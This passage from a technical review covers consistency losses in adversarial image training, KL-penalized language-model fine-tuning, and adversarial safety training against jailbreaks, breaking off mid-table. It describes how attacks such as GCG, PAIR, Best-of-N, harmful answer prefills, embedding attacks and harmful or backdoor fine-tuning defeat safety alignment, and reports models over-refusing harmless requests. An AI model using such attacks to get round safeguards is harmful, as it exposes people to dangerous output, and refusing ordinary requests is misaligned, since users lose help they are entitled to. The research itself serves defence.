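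I would expect this argument to matter most when ε is large compared with the distance between classes.

People can easily recognise CIFAR-10 images after an attack changes their pixel values by up to 8 brightness levels, so images crossing into another class probably doesn't explain much of the accuracy lost in that setting.

### Robust self-training

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, observe that if a person can classify both the clean and the attacked image, then an accurate and robust classifier exists, and a large enough network should be able to represent it. They also find that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and standard training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, which suggests that the gap comes from having too little data. They cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues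 that supports both sides of the dispute. In its model, with infinite data, the trade-off remains when perturbations are large enough to change the true label and disappears when they are smaller.

Raghunathan and colleagues use a linear model with three weights to explain the odd result that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1. The learner's preference for small weights splits this label evenly between the first two weights, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is off by 0.5. If the variance of real inputs is more than three times as large along the second direction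 as along the first, the average error on clean inputs goes up.

Their remedy is *robust self-training*, a method that several groups had introduced in 2019 to improve robustness. A developer first trains a standard model on the labelled images and uses it to label a large unlabelled set. A second model then trains on both sets, with one loss for errors on clean images and another for errors on their attacked versions. In this report's terms, the standard model is a frozen teacher, and its predictions on clean unlabelled images are the anchor.

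For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the second model's clean error is never higher than the first's, and that its robust error equals its clean error. Of all the models that fit the labels and ignore the perturbations, the second model is the one that disagrees least, on average, with the standard model on unlabelled inputs. The true model also meets those two requirements, so moving from the standard model to the nearest model that meets them can't increase the distance to the true model.

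The proof assumes noiseless labels, an exactly linear true relationship, unlimited unlabelled data, and a model that satisfies the robustness requirement perfectly. It also assumes that perturbations never change the right answer, which rules out the striped example. The theorem therefore shows that the trade-off is avoidable when this last assumption holds, but it doesn't refute the argument about excessive invariance.

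The experiments used CIFAR-10, the same limit of 8 brightness levels and 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Consistency loss only on unlabelled images | Yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
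| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The fourth row is the most informative. That method used the same unlabelled images but trained only for agreement between clean and attacked predictions, without a teacher model to provide target labels. Robust self-training with TRADES was more than 6 points better on both measures, so the teacher's labels seem to matter more than the extra images. But the trade-off remained. The best clean accuracy among the robust models was 3.4 points below standard training and 4.6 below a standard model that also trained on the unlabelled images.

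With rotations and small shifts, by contrast, training on the worst of ten random changes raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Whether consistency lowers accuracy thus depends on which changes the model has to ignore.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training has another weakness, called *robust overfitting*. Late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a network with standard adversarial training reached 52.67% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint but had dropped to 44.86% by the end of training.

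Tack and colleagues add a consistency loss between two attacked images. They augment the same picture in two random ways, attack each copy separately, and penalise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions:

JS(P || Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M), where M = ½(P + Q)

This is symmetric, so neither copy is the anchor. The true labels are again the anchor, through the ordinary adversarial loss on both copies. The idea is that an attack usually pushes a picture towards the class it most resembles after its own, and that this class should be the same for both copies.

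Most of the gain in final robust accuracy came from AutoAugment, a varied set of image changes, which raised it from 44.86% to 55.18% without any consistency loss. Adding the consistency loss, as the full method does, raised it another 1.2 points to 56.38%. Matching the predictions on unattacked copies instead raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01% but lowered robust accuracy to 53.11%, so agreement between clean images did not carry over to attacked ones.

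Early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint rather than the last, is a simpler way to limit overfitting and a stricter baseline. For TRADES on a larger network, the full method raised the final model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, from 46.17% to 51.94%. At the best checkpoints, this accuracy was 53.02% without the method and 53.11% with it. The method raised the clean accuracy of those checkpoints from 84.30% to 87.92%, so its main benefit over early stopping in this case was a smaller loss of capability.

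Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, compared two ways to measure the divergence between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images. Squared error reduced overfitting more than KL divergence and gave higher robust accuracy on the test set, but it gave the lowest clean accuracy. They then used a Mean Teacher's predictions as the anchor, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.79 points over standard adversarial training.

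### When measured agreement misleads

All of these robust accuracies depend on the attack used in testing. If the attack fails to find the worst change, the model looks more consistent than it is. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) is a well-known example. The method trains a model to classify clean and attacked images, and penalizes the distance between their *logits*, the raw scores behind the class probabilities. It appeared to raise accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran a stronger attack within the same limits and reduced the accuracy to 0.6%.

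A model can reach a low consistency loss by becoming stable throughout the allowed region, or only at the points where the training attack tends to land. The second outcome is common when developers save time by using a single attack step. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy under the one-step attack can then rise above accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under a multi-step attack falls to nearly zero. One of the paper's models, trained with changes of 8 brightness levels, did well against one-step changes of 6 levels but badly against changes of 2, although a robust model would handle the smaller change too. Clean accuracy stays about the same, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

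TRADES has held up much better. On the project's code page, Zhang, Yu and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their released CIFAR-10 model and listed the results. The model's robust accuracy, originally 56.61%, fell to 53.08% under AutoAttack and to 52.92% under the strongest attack on the list, from December 2020. Testing only with weak attacks would have made the model look much more robust, since it scored 81.24% against one of them.

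The best CIFAR-10 models have since improved on both measures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model against changes of up to 8 brightness levels has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the original TRADES model. It dates from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier's. Bunzel could compare 41 of the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, and their clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the average gap was 14 points for the ten models with an exact match.

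## Keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its original distribution

A consistency loss can also compare two versions of a model on the same prompt. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually want to change one part of its behaviour and keep the rest, so they often penalise it for moving away from the original model, which serves as the anchor.

Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its original distribution is most common in reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

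### The penalty and its optimum

Write π₀ for the original model, π for the model in training and r(y) for the reward of answer y. For a single prompt, training maximises

J(π) = E over y from π [ r(y) ] − β KL(π || π₀)

The penalty is a reverse KL, and β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from π₀. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. In practice, this collapse makes the text repetitive and less fluent.

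To find the optimum with the penalty, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β ln Z. Now put this in place of the reward in J, and write the penalty as the average of β ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ). The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π || π*) + β ln Z

The last term does not depend on π, and the KL is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

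Suppose the original model responds to the film-wrapped shoplifting request with a short refusal 30% of the time, an explained refusal 10% of the time and compliance 60% of the time. Both kinds of refusal get a reward of 1, and compliance gets 0. With β = 0.5, the optimum is 62% short refusals, 21% explained refusals and 17% compliance. With β = 0.1, it is 75% short refusals, 25% explained refusals and less than 0.01% compliance. Short refusals stay three times as common as explained ones at any β because both get the same reward.

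Training with this penalty therefore matches the model to a target distribution, π*. It minimises KL(π || π*), whereas the penalty itself measures the distance to π₀. Korbak and colleagues describe π₀ as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and π* as the updated belief. On this view, training can fail because the target doesn't capture what people want or because the model doesn't match the target. If every answer has the same reward, π* equals π₀, and the objective reduces to consistency with the original model, which is also what a retain loss on harmless prompts encourages.

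*Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book notes that RL is equivalent to reverse-KL matching only when the objective includes the KL penalty, which some RL runs leave out.

### Fitting the target with other divergences

Once the target is explicit, a developer can fit it with a different divergence. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derived one training rule that covers a whole family of them. The current model writes an answer, the rule gives it a score based on the ratio of the target probability p(y) to the model's own probability π(y), and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. Only the score changes from one divergence to another:

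| Divergence | Score, up to a constant | Target 40%, model 1% | Target 0.1%, model 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 40 | 0.0025 |
| Reverse KL | ln(p/π) | 3.7 | −6.0 |
| Total variation | +0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln(1 + p/π) − ln 2 | 3.0 | −0.7 |

The average forward-KL score is always 1, so an answer that the model gives 400 times too often scores only 1 below average. Reverse KL penalises that answer heavily. All four versions learn from the model's own text, so the source of the text stays the same when the divergence changes.

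Most of the experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. When the goal was positive sentiment, reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score, but its outputs had low diversity and the model moved far from the original. It achieved the lowest reverse KL from the target but did not reduce the other three divergences, while each of the other versions reduced all four.

When the goal was to include a particular word, forward KL did worst, even as measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that noise is the cause, because a single rare answer with a very large p/π can dominate a batch. Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to produce high reward and low diversity, and forward KL tended to do the opposite. Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise in every trade-off they plotted. The ranking on the sentiment task stayed the same in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by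 current standards.

Go and colleagues also used targets that came from a model of the same architecture, because the network may be unable to represent other targets exactly. Diversity under reverse KL still fell early in training, but then it recovered, and the model eventually covered the rest of the target.

### Does reverse KL settle on one answer?

According to a common rule, reverse KL is *mode-seeking* (the trained model concentrates on one cluster of good answers) and forward KL is *mass-covering* (the model spreads over all of them). The textbook example fits a single bell curve to a target with two humps. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both.

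Recent work on language models still relies on this rule. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods that minimise reverse KL are susceptible to collapse for this reason. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes lost diversity and forgetting to the reverse-KL penalty. It replaces the penalty with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon, and reports that models trained this way solve more problems both on the first try and within several tries.

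GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the rule for RL with a KL penalty. The rule applies when the match is imperfect, but a language model is flexible enough to match both humps. This agrees with the recovery that Go and colleagues saw. GX-Chen and colleagues then ask whether the target itself is diverse. From the formula for π*, the relative probability of any two answers is

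π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

If two correct answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model. If their rewards differ, the ratio changes by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. A model that has collapsed onto one answer may therefore have optimized its training objective correctly.

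If explained refusals in the shoplifting example had a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, they would be as common as short refusals at β ≈ 0.09 and more than 7,000 times as common at β = 0.01.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this with a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. However, the proof shows only that every answer possible under π₀ keeps a probability above zero. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, but no user would ever see an answer that unlikely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the reward term and finds that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

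Switching the penalty to forward KL is also different from fitting the same target with forward KL, as Go and colleagues did. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it changes the target to

β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the original rewards and β = 0.1, this target complies with the wrapped shoplifting request 5.8% of the time, while the reverse-KL target does so less than 0.01% of the time. The forward penalty preserves more of what the original model did, including the compliance. Short refusals remain three times as common as explained ones in both targets.

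The gains in *The Choice of Divergence* could therefore come from a better target rather than from mass-covering. The direction of the KL can still matter if training stops before the model recovers its diversity, but a developer who wants varied answers should look first at β and the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the original model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target. They report that this improves quality and diversity with either direction of KL.

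### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the damage from RL with the damage from *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains on a fixed set of answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language model, they measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding.

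Comparisons between RL and SFT depend on the learning rate and other settings, so the study trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. RL improved performance on the new task while leaving older abilities nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so explicit regularization toward the original model can't explain the difference.

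Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any method. They proposed KL(π₀ || π), averaged over prompts from the new task, which a developer can measure without any data from the old ones. They tested it on a problem small enough for hundreds of runs. They trained a small network to classify clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing task. The network's output was a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even image, so many different distributions had perfect accuracy.

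A curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, total variation 80%, and measures of change in the weights or activations between 34% and 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%. The small difference between forward and reverse KL is not much reason to prefer one over the other in a training loss.

The digit task also shows that two perfectly accurate models can be at different distances from the original. The first round of training drew labels evenly from all digits of the right parity, so an ideal starting model would give each even digit a 20% chance on an image of an even digit. A model that keeps this distribution is at zero distance from the original. One that always answers "0" is just as accurate on these images, but its reverse KL from the original is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and its forward KL is infinite. One of the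 SFT runs used labels that were always "0" for even digits.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran two controls to test whether forgetting depends more on distance from the original model than on the training method. In the first, they calculated which of the most accurate label distributions was closest to the original model's, then ran SFT on labels drawn from it. The resulting model forgot less than the one trained with RL. In the second, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Fixed data can therefore preserve old abilities if the answers are close to what the original model would have produced.

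In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tested why RL stays close to the original model. RL differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones, so they tried all four combinations of these features on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave results like full RL, while using fixed answers and lowering the probability of wrong ones gave results like SFT. The first method has the same loss as SFT on each answer, so the difference between them came from sampling the model's own answers.

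If a model discards its wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, the result is the fully correct distribution closest to the original in reverse KL. Repeating this step provably leads to the fully correct model closest to the original, but the proof requires a mathematical condition that neural networks generally don't meet.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached much the same result independently, with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average loss on the others, including two safety benchmarks, all in percentage points:

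| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

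These RL runs included a KL penalty, but removing it changed little, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The penalty therefore seems to contribute less to retention than on-policy sampling does, at least in runs of this length.

The SFT answers in the table came from a larger model, so their unfamiliar style might have caused the forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this by running SFT on correct answers written by the original model, and the model still forgot a lot. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Off-policy methods such as BCT may therefore cause forgetting too, but the comparison is loose because BCT trains on a different kind of prompt and is meant to preserve an existing behaviour.

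The two papers disagree about how well KL predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting in two of their smaller models. This was a harsh test because they pooled tasks whose typical KL values differ by orders of magnitude, but even within a single task, a lower KL can accompany more forgetting. On MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 when it trained on its own answers, and 28.9 points at a KL of 48.4 when it trained on the larger model's. KL seems good at separating RL from SFT but less reliable at ranking two kinds of SFT.

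Chen and colleagues also give a reason why reverse KL might preserve old abilities, which the mode-seeking rule would not predict. They simulated a target with one hump for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old hump while learning the new one under reverse KL, and 0.64 under forward KL. When the model had two bell curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other largely in place, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new hump was farther away.

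None of these experiments trained a model to refuse jailbreaks. A safety method has to change the model's original answers on jailbreak-wrapped prompts, so a small KL on those prompts may only mean that the method has not worked. The more useful lesson is that the refusals a method trains should be close to the ones the model already gives. On-policy training, as in OPCT, is one way to do this.

### When a refusal depends on its first few words

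A single KL figure for a whole answer can hide where in the answer the change occurs. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern the paper calls *shallow safety alignment*.

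The opening of an answer strongly affects the rest. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only to 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version continued it 42.1% of the time. Fine-tuning the chat version on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and changed its predictions for the first tokens most.

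One remedy is to train the model to refuse even after a harmful opening to its answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also included harmless requests with the model's original answers as a retain loss. The attack success rate with five supplied tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, while helpfulness, measured by win rate against an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This method is close to consistency training where the perturbations are changes to the start of the answer.

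*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm is still detectable in a model's internal activations deep into a harmful answer, most clearly at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model may therefore still represent the harm even where this no longer affects its output. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a similar token-by-token measure and found that training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including well past the opening.

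The second remedy from Qi and colleagues protects the opening while a customer fine-tunes the model on other data. It changes the weight that each training token has in ordinary SFT. If ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original chat model, the weight is

w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

with a separate β for each position. At the start ρ is 1, so every token has full weight. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it was, its weight is 0.48 in first position, 0.02 in positions two to five and 0.89 later on. They also derive this loss from RL with a KL penalty whose strength varies by position. Unlike an explicit KL penalty, it never pulls a token back towards the anchor and only slows its rise.

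The loss needs a *warm-up*, a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten steps, because the constraint has no effect at the very start. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, with scores for summarisation, database queries and school mathematics in the last two columns:

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, SFT (%) | ASR, SFT with warm-up (%) | ASR, constrained with warm-up (%) | Task score, SFT with warm-up (%) | Task score, constrained with warm-up (%) |
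|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 4.6 | – | – |
| "Obedient agent" identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 8.1 | – | – |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 80.5 | 10.9 | – | – |
| Summarisation | 23.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 41.6 | 37.4 |

The constraint makes a very large difference when the data is harmful. When the data is harmless, the warm-up alone provides most of the safety gain, and the constraint adds little while lowering the mathematics score by 4.2 points. Gemma, the other model tested, had no such drop.

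The choice of tokens to constrain matters a great deal. With β at 2 for every token, the ASR after training on harmful examples was 0.5%, but the mathematics score fell to 2.1%, well below the model's 25.5% before fine-tuning. With β at 0.1 throughout, the model kept its task scores, but the ASR was 86.2%. Holding only the opening tokens close to the original model preserved most of the safety and most of the task performance. Qi and colleagues suggest the method for companies that let customers fine-tune models through a service, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can train with the ordinary loss.

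## Adversarial training of language models with a KL term on harmless prompts

Safety training has to change how the original model answers jailbreaks, so adversarial training pushes the model towards refusal on attacked harmful prompts and towards its original behaviour on harmless ones. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026), uses a forward KL term to preserve behaviour on harmless prompts.

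### Attacking the embeddings

DAT builds on continuous adversarial training (CAT). Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues designed CAT to avoid a slow search through text (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, 2024). An earlier method, R2D2, searches for strings of tokens that make the model comply, which takes about 2,570 passes through the model for each attacked prompt. CAT instead changes the prompt's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. Gradients show directly which way to move these numbers, so 20 passes are enough. Over a full training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes and CAT used 234,000.

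For each harmful prompt, CAT takes ten steps that make a chosen harmful answer more likely, and keeps every embedding within a distance ε of its original value. For the 7-billion-parameter models, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. CAT then holds this change δ fixed and updates the weights to reduce

L = E[ ln p(h | x + δ) − ln p(r | x + δ) ] − E[ ln p(a | u) ]

Here h is the harmful answer to prompt x, r is the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that", and a is a dataset's answer to a harmless prompt u. The three terms also have weights, omitted here. Because r is always the same, the model is trained on harmful prompts toward a fixed sentence rather than toward its own response to the clean prompt.

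The first term has no lower limit because the model can always make the harmful answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests, so they removed almost all of its effect once it passed a cut-off.

Users can't type perturbed embeddings, so it was unclear whether this training would help against attacks written in text. On Mistral 7B, CAT reduced the success rate of GCG, which optimises a string to append to the request, from 87.5% to 17.5%. It reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, only from 90% to 77.5%. These figures come from 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

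*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Fu and Wang study a simplified linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error under attack that falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. This reasoning may not hold for a full language model, but a regulariser derived from the theory improved the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness on real models.

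The same work by Xhonneux and colleagues shows that a test can easily miss over-refusal. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the harmful training requests were mostly blunt commands. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as blunt commands. Its MMLU score looked normal because the standard test omits the *chat template*, the formatting that marks a conversation. With the template, the model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. A Zephyr model trained with CAT had the same problem, refusing 217.

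A second method in the paper, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It measures how much training has raised the odds of refusal against the harmful answer, using the original model on the *clean* prompt as the baseline:

h = ln[ p(r | x + δ) / p(h | x + δ) ] − ln[ p₀(r | x) / p₀(h | x) ]

The loss is (g − 1/(2β))², where g is the quantity above. At β = 0.25 the target for g is 2, which means odds of refusal about 7.4 times as high as the original model's. If the target were 0, this would be a consistency loss on the odds. The finite target keeps CAPO from raising the odds of refusal indefinitely. Phi-3-Mini answered 90% of the harmless requests after CAPO training, compared with 65% after CAT. But CAPO never trains on harmless prompts, so any protection of the model's behaviour on them is indirect.

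### Copying an answer or matching a distribution

The last term in CAT's loss is cross-entropy on answers from UltraChat, a public set of instructional conversations. This retain loss trains the model to write like UltraChat rather than to preserve how it already writes.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the attack to the activations of several later layers instead of to the embeddings. For harmless prompts, latent adversarial training (LAT) can use either cross-entropy or KL(p₀(· | u) || p(· | u)), where p₀ is the frozen original model.

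Suppose the original model begins its answer to the shop owner's question with "Watch" 50% of the time, "Common" 30% and "Look" 20%. After some safety training, it says "Sorry" 20% of the time, and the other openings have shrunk in proportion. The dataset's answer happens to begin with "Common". The last two rows show how strongly each retain loss pushes the raw score of each word up or down:

| | "Watch" | "Common" | "Look" | "Sorry" |
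|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Current probability | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Push from KL | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| Push from cross-entropy | −0.40 | +0.76 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

Both losses lower the probability of "Sorry" equally strongly. KL restores the useful openings to their old proportions, while cross-entropy raises the one word in the dataset, "Common", at the expense of the others. Before safety training has changed the model, the KL gradient is zero, but cross-entropy already pulls the model towards "Common".

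Averaged over many examples, cross-entropy training pushes the model toward the habits of whoever wrote the dataset. If the developer sampled the answers from the original model instead, the average push would match that of forward KL, but with more noise. Replacing UltraChat's answers with a KL term therefore reduces the noise and also pulls the model toward its original behavior instead of the dataset's. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that KL helps most when the harmless data is poor relative to the model, which fits this account. The example also suggests that the benefit should appear more in the quality of answers than in the number of refusals.

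The direction of the KL matters here too. Reverse KL penalises needless refusals more than forward KL does, because the original model rarely made them. If the probability of opening with "Sorry" rises from 0.1% to 20% and the other openings shrink in proportion, forward KL is 0.22 nats and reverse KL is 0.88. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), on removing chosen knowledge from language models, describes forward KL as the standard retain loss in that field, but *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) writes the usual KL retain loss in the reverse order.

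Little evidence supports the switch from cross-entropy to KL. Sheshadri and colleagues report that KL generally worked better, but their published runs use cross-entropy for Llama 2 and KL for Llama 3, so the model changes along with the loss. Hu and colleagues cite that work and their own preliminary findings as reasons for using KL in both DAT and their CAT baseline, but they removed CAT's cut-offs at the same time. Neither paper includes an ablation that isolates the switch.

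The closest comparison is across papers. On Llama-3-8B, the CAT baseline with KL lost 0.1 points on MMLU. Two CAT models trained with cross-entropy in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) lost 0.8 and 1.5 points. The model with KL lost less, as expected, but the difference is small, and the training and test settings differed.

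A retain loss can match activations instead of outputs. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, penalise the distance between the original and the current model's activations on harmless text. On harmful answers, they train the current model's activations to have no similarity in direction to the original's. This interrupts a harmful answer whatever prompt led to it, so training doesn't require searching for attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, fell from 8.05 to 8.00.

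Zou and colleagues measured a 9.6% success rate for an attack on the embeddings. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few changes to such an attack and reached 100%. Ordinary users can't carry out this attack, but the result shows that the original test overestimated how robust the defence was.

### Widening the set of prompts

CAT searches near each training prompt, so it may miss requests that are worded differently. Hu and colleagues point out that models which withstand an optimised attack can still fail when a user rephrases the request in the past tense or translates it. DAT is meant to cover more of these wordings before the embedding attack begins.

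It uses a *diffusion language model*, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of writing only from left to right. Given the start of a harmful answer, this model fills in prompts that could have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour in a training set and kept the 16 most effective, which gave 1,600 prompts. DAT then applies the embedding attack to each one. The full loss is

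L = E[ max over δ of ( ln p(h | x + δ) − ln p(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ E[ KL( p₀(· | u) || p(· | u) ) ]

The perturbation here does not have to be small. Hu and colleagues set ε so high that it does not constrain the perturbation, and limit the attack only by its number of steps, 20 for Llama and 40 for Qwen.

They also prove that if the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most ε′ in total variation, and the loss is at most M in absolute value, then the risk on the generated prompts differs from the real risk by at most 2Mε′. Nobody has measured ε′ for this diffusion model, so the theorem doesn't show that its prompts are close enough to real ones. Clipping the loss would guarantee a finite M, but DAT removes CAT's cut-offs.

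### Results on Llama and Qwen

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used Best-of-N, which makes random changes such as scrambled words and odd capitals, and a direct attack that samples 1,000 answers to the plain request. The inpainting attack uses diffusion-generated prompts. An attack counts as successful if any of its attempts works. *MixAT*, one of the baselines, trains on both text and embedding attacks. All figures are percentages:

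| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama3-8B | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama3-8B | Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
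| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
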